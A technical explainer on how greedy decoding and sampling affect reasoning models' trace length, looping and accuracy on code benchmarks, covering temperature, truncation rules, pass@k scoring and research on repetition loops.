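# Greedy decoding and sampling in reasoning models: effects on trace length, code accuracy and evaluation

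## How a reasoning model chooses tokens and how code benchmarks score the result

A large language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to these probabilities. Reasoning models write out a long stretch of working before they answer, and the decoding rule picks every token of that working too. On a hard programming problem, it may pick tens of thousands of tokens before the program is complete.

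Published measurements give less support than one might expect to the common claim that greedy decoding makes reasoning models' traces shorter and their code worse. Interpreting these measurements requires some knowledge of what the decoding rule does and what a benchmark score counts.

### From logits to a token

The pieces are called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or, in code, a run of spaces, and a current model has a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With u for the logits and T for a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

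$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Suppose a model has just written "First," while working out how to find duplicates in a list. To keep the arithmetic simple, we'll assume its vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Logit | T = 0 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 2.0 | 100% | 70.5% | 58.3% |
| hash | 1.4 | 0% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| scan | 0.2 | 0% | 3.5% | 9.6% |

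At T = 1 the logits go into the formula unchanged. Dividing them by 0.6 widens the gaps between them and moves probability towards "sort". Temperatures above 1 shrink the gaps and flatten the distribution. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at any temperature.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software simply takes the token with the highest logit, which makes temperature 0 the same as greedy decoding. The formula approaches the same result as T falls toward 0, and *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) describes the distribution as collapsing onto that one token. In this example, greedy decoding picks "sort" every time, while sampling at T = 0.6 picks "hash" in about one of four attempts. The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new logits from the longer text, and the procedure repeats, so an attempt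 that begins with "hash" may well end in a different program.

Greedy decoding should in principle give identical text on every run. However, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that rounding errors, which vary with the hardware, can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses.

### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced a weakness of sampling from the full distribution to its tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up fairly often. If the tail held 1% of the probability at each step, a trace of 10,000 tokens would contain about 100 tokens from it. A truncation rule removes unlikely tokens before the draw and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. Three such rules are widely used.

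Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, introduced later in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, usually 5% to 10%. Its cutoff therefore rises and falls with the top token's probability.

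At T = 1 in the example, top-k with k = 2 drops "scan" and leaves "sort" and "hash" at roughly 65% and 35%. Top-p with p = 0.95 keeps all three tokens because the first two together reach only 90%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets its cutoff at 5.8% and also keeps all three. At T = 0.6, both top-p and min-p drop "scan" because the first two tokens together reach 96% and the min-p cutoff rises to 7.1%. Top-k with k = 1 is equivalent to greedy decoding. None of the three rules removes the top token, so they don't affect greedy decoding.

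That result assumes that the software applies temperature before truncation. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used packages for running models (Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang) do so, while llama.cpp truncates first by default. With llama.cpp's order, "scan" would survive at T = 0.6, so two laboratories can use the same parameter values and still sample from different sets of tokens.

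The choice of truncation rule matters more at high temperatures. Roush and colleagues counted the tokens that each rule kept in long pieces of writing by ten models. Top-p at 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens per step at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2, while min-p at 0.1 kept 1 and 14. On programming problems, the rules performed about equally well at ordinary settings. Qwen3.8-27B solved between 61% and 64% of a set of contest problems with every rule they tried at temperatures up to 1. Most evaluations of reasoning models stay in that range, so the temperature usually deserves more attention than the truncation rule.

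### The trace and the program share one budget

A reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. One well-documented example is the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). For its precursor, R1-Zero, the developers used a template that told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and then its answer between another. They rewarded the model for following this format and for correct final answers, which they could check for contest code by running it on test cases. They deliberately did not reward the content of the reasoning. As training went on, the traces grew longer, and the model more often checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches.

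The decoding rule applies in the same way to the trace and the program, which form one stream of tokens. Whoever runs the model sets a maximum length for this stream, called the token budget. DeepSeek-AI capped outputs at 32,768 tokens for most of R1-Zero's training and at 65,536 near the end. In their tests, Yuan and colleagues gave reasoning models 32,768 tokens and ordinary models 2,048.

If the budget is 32,768 tokens and the program needs 500, the trace has to end by about token 32,268. If the model is still reasoning at the limit, which is called overflow, it has produced no program, and the grader records a failure even if the reasoning was nearly complete. Trace length and accuracy are therefore not independent. A decoding rule that makes some traces overflow will lower the score even if the model is no worse at choosing an algorithm.

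### How benchmarks grade a program

Code benchmarks are fixed collections of programming problems with an automatic way to mark the answers. Most use a marking method that goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper in which OpenAI presented its early code model Codex. Chen and colleagues argued that comparing a model's program with a reference solution word by word works badly, because very different programs can do the same job. They instead ran each program on unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

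Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives the first line of a Python function and a short description, and writes the rest of the function. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 tasks for entry-level programmers. Each task has three tests, and the reference solutions average 6.8 lines.

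HumanEval has so few tests per problem that wrong programs can pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version lost the order in its last step but still passed all the original tests. The paper introduced HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, whatever the decoding rule.

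BigCodeBench is closer to everyday work, with 1,140 practical tasks that use existing software libraries and a harder subset of about 150. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, point out that writing a short function often amounts to translating its description into code, whereas a contest problem requires the solver to find an algorithm. Contest problem statements run to several paragraphs, time limits rule out many of the obvious methods, and a solution can take over a hundred lines. Their benchmark, CodeContests, draws on the contest site Codeforces and adds generated tests, because 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests in existing collections of contest problems were wrong. With the extra tests, the figure was 4%.

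*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) gathers problems from three contest sites and records when each appeared, so that evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The collection keeps growing, and at the end of May 2024 it held 511 problems (182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard) with about 17 tests each. One small DeepSeek model solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. Jain and colleagues suspect that such models had been overfitted to HumanEval-style tasks, so the drop may not be due to difficulty alone.

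The important difference for studying decoding is how much one wrong decision can affect the result. A seven-line function seldom leaves much choice of method, but in a contest problem an early choice of algorithm can determine the outcome, and that choice depends on a handful of tokens in the trace.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests, averaged over the problems. Pass@1 is the case of a single attempt. One could measure pass@k by making exactly k attempts per problem and seeing whether any succeeds, but the result varies a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues make a larger number of attempts n, count the c correct ones, and compute

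$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem. The denominator counts the ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked from the pile are all wrong.

With n = 10 attempts, of which c = 3 are correct, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, which is the share of correct attempts. Of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. Pass@8 is exactly 1, because only seven attempts failed and any set of eight must include a success.

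Chen and colleagues' formula is an unbiased estimator, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. They show that the simpler calculation, which uses the estimated success rate of 0.3 to get 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.832, is biased and gives too low a value on average.

Li and colleagues use a variant of pass@k for contests, in which a system writes many programs but may submit only a few, typically ten. Pass@k is the special case in which the system may submit every program it writes.

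### Two meanings of pass@1

P_q(T) is the probability that one attempt at problem q succeeds at temperature T, and pass@1 is the average of P_q(T) over the problems. With sampling, P_q(T) can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and estimating it takes repeated attempts. With greedy decoding, every attempt in principle produces the same program, so P_q(0) is either 0 or 1 and one run is enough to determine it. A problem that a model solves in three of ten sampled attempts adds 0.3 to the total under sampling, but either 0 or 1 under greedy decoding, depending on whether the greedy program is correct.

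Both averages are called pass@1. Liu and colleagues reported both for the same models on HumanEval, taking the sampled figure from the best of four temperatures. Phind-CodeLlama scored 71.3% with greedy decoding and 71.6% with sampling, while WizardCoder-CodeLlama, a model of the same size, scored 73.2% and 61.6%. Comparing one model's greedy score with the other's sampled score could therefore get their ranking backwards.

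*PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on another Python benchmark, notes that pass@1 is reported for most code models, but the number of attempts used to calculate it varies widely. StarCoder's evaluation used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models accessed through a paid API. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects the code, scores every condition with a single greedy run.

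| Source | Benchmark | What lies behind "pass@1" |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | HumanEval | 200 sampled attempts per problem, top-p 0.95, tuned temperature |
| Jain and colleagues | LiveCodeBench | 10 sampled attempts, T = 0.2, top-p 0.95 |
| Roush and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 2 sampled attempts, several temperatures and truncation rules |
| BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench | one greedy run |
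| *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* | HumanEval+ | one greedy run |

### Why greedy decoding became a convention

The practice of scoring code with greedy decoding did not start with the two benchmarks of 2021. Chen and colleagues and Austin and colleagues both used sampling. Austin and colleagues made 80 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.5 and used greedy decoding only in a side experiment, where the model predicted a program's output.

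One reason for the change was to save time and money. A greedy pass over HumanEval requires generating 164 programs, while taking 200 samples per problem requires 32,800. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with greedy decoding only, citing time and cost. Another reason was repeatability. *SpecEval* (2024), a benchmark of how well models understand code, uses greedy decoding so that others can reproduce its results. It also cites earlier findings that greedy decoding does better on reasoning and coding tasks.

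The convention also suited the outputs of the time, because a seven-line function leaves a model little room to repeat itself. For nearly all the models that Liu and colleagues sampled, the best temperature for pass@1 was 0.2, the lowest sampling temperature they tried. Greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0, was therefore close to the best setting and took less compute.

Evaluators kept using greedy decoding when they moved to reasoning models. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes T = 0 as the common default for reasoning tasks, although DeepSeek advises a different setting for R1. The argument for saving compute has become stronger, since one pass over the 175 problems that Roush and colleagues took from LiveCodeBench can use nearly 6 million tokens at their budget of about 32,000 per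 problem, and ten passes can use nearly 60 million. The argument that outputs are short no longer applies to a model that may write 30,000 tokens before its first line of code.

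## Theory: why the most probable token at each step can lead to a wrong program

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which may be a poor choice for the program as a whole at many points in a trace of tens of thousands of tokens. Three arguments, each with its own assumptions, explain how this can lead to a wrong program. There is also a good argument for the opposite view, that random draws introduce errors and a long output gives them many chances to do so.

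### Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that choosing the most probable token at every step doesn't guarantee the most probable text. For example, a model can begin with token A or token B, and each has two possible continuations.

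| First token | Continuation | Probability of the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | first (0.5) | 0.30 |
| A (0.6) | second (0.5) | 0.30 |
| B (0.4) | first (0.9) | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | second (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks A first and ends on a path with probability 0.30, although a path through B has probability 0.36. A's probability of 0.6 is the total for all texts that begin with A, so it can be high even if each of those texts is improbable.

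Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) show in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable text if that text holds more than half of the total probability. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These factors are all at most one, so none can be smaller than the product. Every token of that text therefore has a probability above one half when its turn comes, which makes it the top choice. They also show that the threshold cannot be lower.

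Long traces fall far below this threshold. For a trace of 10,000 tokens to have a probability above 50%, its tokens would need an average probability of about 99.993%. Even at 99.9% per token, the whole trace has a probability of only about 1 in 22,000.

Searching directly for the most probable text is impractical. Huang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, treats greedy decoding as a crude approximation to this search. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step, typically finds more probable texts than greedy decoding does.

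Huang and colleagues indirectly tested whether missing the most probable text reduces accuracy, using seven models and six tasks. They sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding, so sampling could find texts that were more probable than the greedy one and often better. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) reports no such effect in an arithmetic puzzle about two trains. The greedy answer of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had a log-probability of −32.84, compared with −52.63 for a reference solution that Ma and Liu wrote. However, the greedy answer was already correct, and a single human-written solution poorly represents all the other texts the model could have produced.

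### The most probable text can be wrong

The first argument matters for accuracy only if more probable texts tend to be better. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* why they need not be. Training on text fits the model to how often sequences occur, so a highly probable sequence is typical but can still be false. Reasoning models are a partial exception because rewarding correct answers in training should align probability more closely with correctness, though not completely.

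*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) reports that the most probable translation under a machine translation model is often the empty string. The 2024 survey illustrates the general problem with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it will practically never occur, because a typical run has about 51 heads. Similarly, the most probable text can be unlike what a model usually writes.

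For code, the important version of this argument concerns the choice of algorithm. Suppose that a model takes approach A with probability 0.55 and approach B with probability 0.45. A leads to a correct program 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. The success rate of a sampled attempt is

$$0.55 \times 0.2 + 0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.47$$

Greedy decoding always chooses A. For any one problem, it either solves it on every run or never does, but across many problems of this kind it would solve about 20%, provided that it carries out A no better than a typical sampled attempt does.

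That proviso may not hold, since greedy decoding may well carry out an approach more reliably than sampling does. The example also assumes that each approach has its own opening token. If a model can introduce approach A with "hash", "dictionary" or "set", A's probability of 0.55 is split among three tokens, and greedy decoding may start on B instead. A reasoning model can also switch approaches partway through, and if it abandons A after a few thousand tokens, it has lost only part of its token budget.

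The argument depends most on the less popular approach being the better one. If we swap the two success rates, a sampled attempt succeeds 53% of the time and greedy decoding about 80%. Huang and colleagues found that correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones in most of the cases they examined, which suggests that the popular approach is more often the right one. The argument therefore applies only to problems where the obvious method fails. Such problems are probably more common in contests than in HumanEval.

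Some evidence suggests that a few positions in a trace matter more than the rest. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) had a model solve each of 500 competition mathematics problems once and measured how uncertain it was about every token. They then cut the solutions where uncertainty had just jumped and where it had hardly risen, and generated the rest again 16 times from each cut. The number of different final answers was 63% of the number of attempts after the large jumps and 47% after the small ones. The difference is in the expected direction but not very large. Even a cut at an unimportant token leaves every later decision open, so the outcome seldom depends on one decision alone.

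### Greedy scores average zeros and ones

The third argument is arithmetic and would apply even if greedy decoding never led a model into a bad approach. Greedy decoding replaces each problem's success rate P_q(T) with a 0 or a 1, so the score depends on which problems get a 1.

A simple assumption is that greedy decoding solves a problem exactly when P_q(T) is above one half. Here are the scores of two imaginary benchmarks with ten problems each:

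| Benchmark | Success rates under sampling | Greedy score | Sampling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | eight problems at 0.9, two at 0.2 | 80% | 76% |
| Hard | two problems at 0.9, eight at 0.3 | 20% | 42% |

Greedy decoding in effect rounds each success rate to 0 or 1. In the easy set, it gains 0.1 on each of eight problems and loses 0.2 on each of two, a net gain of 0.4 problems. In the hard set, it gains 0.1 on each of two problems and loses 0.3 on each of eight, a net loss of 2.2 problems. The same model could therefore look better under greedy decoding on HumanEval and better under sampling on a set of hard contest problems.

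This explanation relies on an assumption that does not hold in general. The assumption is most plausible for questions with a single short answer. If a model answers 42 in 70% of its attempts, 42 is its majority answer, and we might expect greedy decoding to produce it, but even then greedy decoding could produce a different answer.

Programs have no majority answer in this sense. Karan and Du (2025) note in *Reasoning with Sampling* that HumanEval accepts many different solutions to a problem, whereas a mathematics benchmark accepts one answer. A success rate of 70% may be spread over thousands of different programs, each very improbable. The success rate of sampling therefore doesn't determine whether greedy decoding succeeds. Suppose that at the first step one wrong method has probability 0.3 and seven correct methods have 0.1 each. Sampling succeeds 70% of the time, but greedy decoding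 picks the wrong method and always fails. If the 0.3 method is correct and the other seven are wrong, sampling succeeds only 30% of the time and greedy decoding always succeeds.

The theorem of Huang and colleagues does not justify the rule, because its threshold of one half applies to the probability of a single text, while P_q(T) adds up the probabilities of all the texts that end in a correct program. The rule is also ambiguous about temperature, since a problem can have a success rate above one half at T = 0.2 and below it at T = 1. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found problems that a model solves at a high rate with slight randomness but fails under greedy decoding.

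The differences in the table come entirely from the rounding rule, which relates greedy success to sampled success. If the greedy program were only as likely to be correct as a randomly drawn one, we would expect greedy decoding to score the same as sampling, 76% on the easy set and 42% on the hard set. A real model may follow the rule only loosely, in which case greedy decoding would still tend to help on easy sets and hurt on hard ones, but by less than in the table.

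### A low temperature sharpens tokens, not texts

Evaluators can also choose a temperature between 0 and 1, which favours likely tokens but still allows some variety. Karan and Du prove that this does not favour likely texts in the same way, and they call the belief that it does a common misconception.

They compare two ways of sharpening a model's probabilities with an exponent α greater than one. Low-temperature sampling raises the probability of each next token to the power α, where α = 1/T, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. What they call power sampling raises the probability of each complete text to the power α and rescales only once, over all texts. The two methods give a candidate token x the following weights, where y stands for every possible way of continuing the text after x:

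$$w_{\text{low-temperature}}(x) = \Big(\sum_y p(x,y)\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{power}}(x) = \sum_y p(x,y)^{\alpha}$$

The first formula adds up the probabilities of the continuations and then applies the exponent, so only their total matters. The second applies the exponent to each continuation's probability separately, which shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones. The second formula therefore gives more weight to a token that leads to one likely continuation than to a token that leads to many unlikely ones.

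With α = 4, the value that Karan and Du use for most of their experiments, the paths from the earlier table give these results:

| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature (T = 0.25) | 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 16.5% |
| Power sampling | 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴ = 0.0162 | 0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴ = 0.0168 | 50.9% |

The two methods differ more as α grows. Low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks A, while power sampling approaches always producing the single most probable text, which begins with B.

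The disagreement can be much larger. Karan and Du consider one token whose whole probability ε leads to a single continuation and another whose probability ε′ is divided equally among N continuations. Low-temperature sampling favours the second token and power sampling the first whenever

$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{N^{1-1/\alpha}} < \varepsilon < \varepsilon'$$

With α = 4 and N = 16, the left-hand side is ε′/8. Power sampling then gives more weight to a token with probability 0.1 than to one with probability 0.6, because the first token has a single continuation with probability 0.1, while the second has sixteen, each with probability below 0.04. Zhou and colleagues also construct two-token texts for which the two methods hardly ever produce the same output.

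*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the problem to how low-temperature sampling rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every token, regardless of the tokens before it. A token that leads only to weak continuations is therefore not penalized, because the next rescaling hides how weak they were.

Exact power sampling would require summing over every possible continuation at each step. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a later attempt to reduce the method's computation, therefore contrasts temperature, which makes a local change, with power sampling, which reweights whole trajectories. Karan and Du approximate power sampling with a program that repeatedly picks a random position in the text, generates a new ending from there, and keeps or rejects it using a rule that favours more probable texts. On their mathematics problems, this uses nearly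 nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Both groups tested the method on HumanEval. Zhou and colleagues ran their own version of Karan and Du's sampler with α = 5, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.2.

| Model | Tested by | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Karan and Du | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhou and colleagues | 33.0% | 64.3% | 66.8% |
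| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Karan and Du | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zhou and colleagues | 31.0% | 55.8% | 59.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Karan and Du | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Zhou and colleagues | 40.5% | 62.2% | 64.9% |

Power sampling scored higher in every comparison, so sharpening whole texts seems to have an advantage over sharpening tokens. The advantage ranged from 6 to 15 percentage points in one set of tests and from 2 to 4 in the other, so its size is uncertain. The models were also small and wrote at most 3,072 tokens, and the results may not carry over to a model with a trace ten times as long.

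Karan and Du got their best results on the mathematics problems at α = 4, and sharpening further did not improve them. They conclude that maximising the probability of a text is not necessarily the best way to get correct reasoning. This fits the second argument, that the most probable text can be wrong.

### Random draws introduce errors

Lowering the temperature accounts for about two thirds or more of the total improvement in every row of the table. We would expect this if plain sampling often ruins a program by drawing a bad token, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that randomness is good for code.

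Code is unforgiving in this respect. A wrong variable name or a missing bracket can make a program fail every test. If each draw has an independent chance e of introducing a fatal error, the chance that n draws introduce none is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If e is 1 in 10,000, a 500-token program has a 95% chance of containing no unsafe token, but a 30,000-token output has only a 5% chance. If the most probable token is always safe, greedy decoding avoids these failures, and its advantage grows with the length of the output. On this view, reasoning models should benefit more from greedy decoding than older models did.

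Raising the sampling temperature can also make output less accurate. Orly and colleagues describe errors and nonsensical output as drawbacks of a higher temperature. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) tested a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on HumanEval. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 48.2% of the problems at T = 0.6 and 33.5% at T = 1, even though more attempts should favor the more varied output of a higher temperature.

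However, the formula overestimates the danger for a reasoning trace. Many draws are between equally good options, such as two names for a variable, and a reasoning model can correct mistakes in its working. A mistake in the final program is harder to correct, but that program may be only 500 of the 30,000 tokens. Greedy decoding can also make mistakes because the most probable token is sometimes wrong, and in the worst case it repeats the same text in a loop.

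Lowering the temperature or using top-p can also avoid most unlikely tokens while keeping some randomness. If the right token at a step has probability 99% and a fatal one has 1%, sampling at T = 0.6 reduces the chance of the fatal token to about 0.05%. Top-p at 0.95 removes it altogether, because the right token alone exceeds the limit. The error argument is therefore strong against plain sampling at T = 1 but much weaker against the moderate settings that most evaluations of reasoning models use.

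The remaining steps are those where the model is unsure. If a program has ten independent details and the model assigns the right token a 90% probability at each, sampling gets all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while greedy decoding gets them all right every time. Truncation helps little here because a rule that keeps a second approach whose probability is 0.45 may well also keep a wrong detail whose probability is 0.1.

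An example can combine the two effects. Suppose that on a set of hard problems, the model always gives approach A a probability of 0.55 and approach B 0.45, but A is right for only 20% of the problems and B for the other 80%. Each program also has ten details, and the right token for each is always the most probable one. Greedy decoding solves 20% of the problems. Sampling finds the right approach 47% of the time, but it must also pick the right token for all ten details.

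| Probability of the right token for each detail | Greedy score | Sampling score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 42.5% |
| 95% | 20% | 28.1% |
| 90% | 20% | 16.4% |

The break-even point is just under 92%. Below that, greedy decoding does better, even though it starts with the wrong approach on four problems out of five.

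## Controlled experiments on repetition and early commitment

The example above assumes that every attempt ends in a program. However, under greedy decoding the model can fall into a loop and repeat itself until the token budget runs out. It can also finish normally but write a program that uses the wrong approach. A benchmark scores both failures as zero. A loop is visible in the trace, but attributing a wrong approach to greedy decoding requires comparing the attempt with others at the same problem and showing that sampling would have done better.

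Researchers have studied loops in some detail and have a plausible explanation for them. The evidence on early commitment to wrong approaches is more limited, and most of it comes from mathematics and question answering.

### How often reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They generated 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. A response counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times.

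| Model | Looping responses at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and they looped less as the temperature rose. Within a family, smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that they were trained on traces it had written. A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher. But the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its responses and QwQ-32B in only 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what the student learned are a main cause of loops.

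The percentages depend somewhat on the definition. If a 30-gram must appear 60 times, the figure for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B falls from 37% to 22%. A much looser test, which requires a 10-gram to appear ten times, flags 49% of QwQ-32B's responses, but nearly all the extra cases that the researchers inspected were harmless, such as repeated use of a formula. The strict test can miss loops in which a model repeats the same steps in different words.

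Models usually looped more often on harder problems. From each set of 15 problems, Pipis and colleagues took the five that a model solved most often at T = 0.8 and the five it solved least often. At T = 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 models looped more often on the easy problems because they reached an answer to those more often. After presenting the answer, they often got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

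Several ordinary chat models from the same families rarely looped. One likely reason is that reasoning models train on traces full of restatements, checks and fresh starts, all of which a model can repeat. This difference may help explain why greedy decoding caused fewer problems when code benchmarks first adopted it.

A smaller test on 198 difficult science questions found similar patterns across model sizes and between teacher and student. The study included no programming problems. Traces on coding contest problems also contain a lot of restating and checking, so the same failure could easily occur there, but finding out how common it is would require measuring overflow rates on code.

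### Two loops in detail

In one AIME problem, twelve letters are grouped at random into six pairs, and each pair is written as a two-letter word in alphabetical order. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible groupings, but then kept restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order and never returned to the question.

Pipis and colleagues cut this trace where the final loop began and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. In five greedy continuations, the student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at each of two temperatures and had GPT-5 judge whether each one contained a key insight for solving the problem. At T = 0.7, one of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1, the student's count rose to 8, while the teacher's was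 32.

The second trace concerns eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The student made progress here, but it made a mistake in an equation, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. The teacher corrected the mistake in all five greedy continuations from the point where the contradiction first appeared. Later, the student got stuck listing sums of three digits, and the teacher also looped in all five continuations from that point. A long stretch of confused text can apparently make a stronger model loop.

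### Why a model can learn to repeat itself

Real traces are too complicated to show exactly what a model failed to learn. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained small models on an artificial task, adapted from earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan. (They later retrained these models to correct an error in the handling of padding, and the figures below come from the corrected version.)

The task uses a star-shaped graph in which a start node leads to a central root node, and five separate paths lead outward from the root. One path ends at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write a walk from start to goal. In the training examples, the walk takes a step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump represents backtracking in a real trace.

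Most of this is easy to learn, because nearly every node has only one way forward. At the root, however, the model must choose among five paths, and it can identify the right one only by working out where each ends. Small models trained to predict the next token largely fail to learn this choice when the paths are long.

The paper's Proposition 3.1 describes what such a model learns instead. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct action, and the model can't tell them apart. In the training data, the correct action occurs with probability 1 − p, and an easy action, the same in every situation, occurs with probability p. If q₀ is the probability that the model gives to the easy action and qᵢ the probability that it gives to the i-th hard action, its average training loss is

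$$-p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when each probability matches how often the action occurs across all the situations together:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

In the graph task, p = 0.3 and n = 5. A perfect learner would give probability 0.7 to the correct path and 0.3 to the jump back, so greedy decoding would go forward. A model that can't distinguish the paths spreads the 0.7 over all five and gives each 0.14. The jump back still has 0.3, so greedy decoding picks it, returns to the root on the next step, and picks it again. Three indistinguishable paths would be enough to cause this loop, since each would get about 0.23. With two, each would get 0.35 and greedy decoding would go forward.

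The jump was never the most common action in the training data, and it becomes the model's most probable action only because the correct action is harder to learn. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but the effect comes from ordinary training, not from a dislike of risk.

A trained model with about 85 million parameters behaved much as the proposition predicts. Its greedy walks reached the goal 5.48% of the time, well below the 20% expected from guessing randomly among the five paths. With shorter paths, the same kind of model learned the right choice and the loops disappeared, but they returned in smaller models. On a version of the short-path task, a twelve-layer model made no jumps from the root to the start under greedy decoding, while a two-layer model averaged about 10 per walk and a one-layer model about 53. Smaller models also loop more among real models.

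### What a higher temperature can and cannot repair

We apply the temperature formula to the probabilities from the proposition to see how sampling affects this kind of loop. For the table, we assume that the model's choice depends only on where it is in the graph.

| Temperature | Chance of jumping back from the root | Average jumps before taking a path | Chance that the path is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
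| 0 | 100% | no end | – |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 20% |

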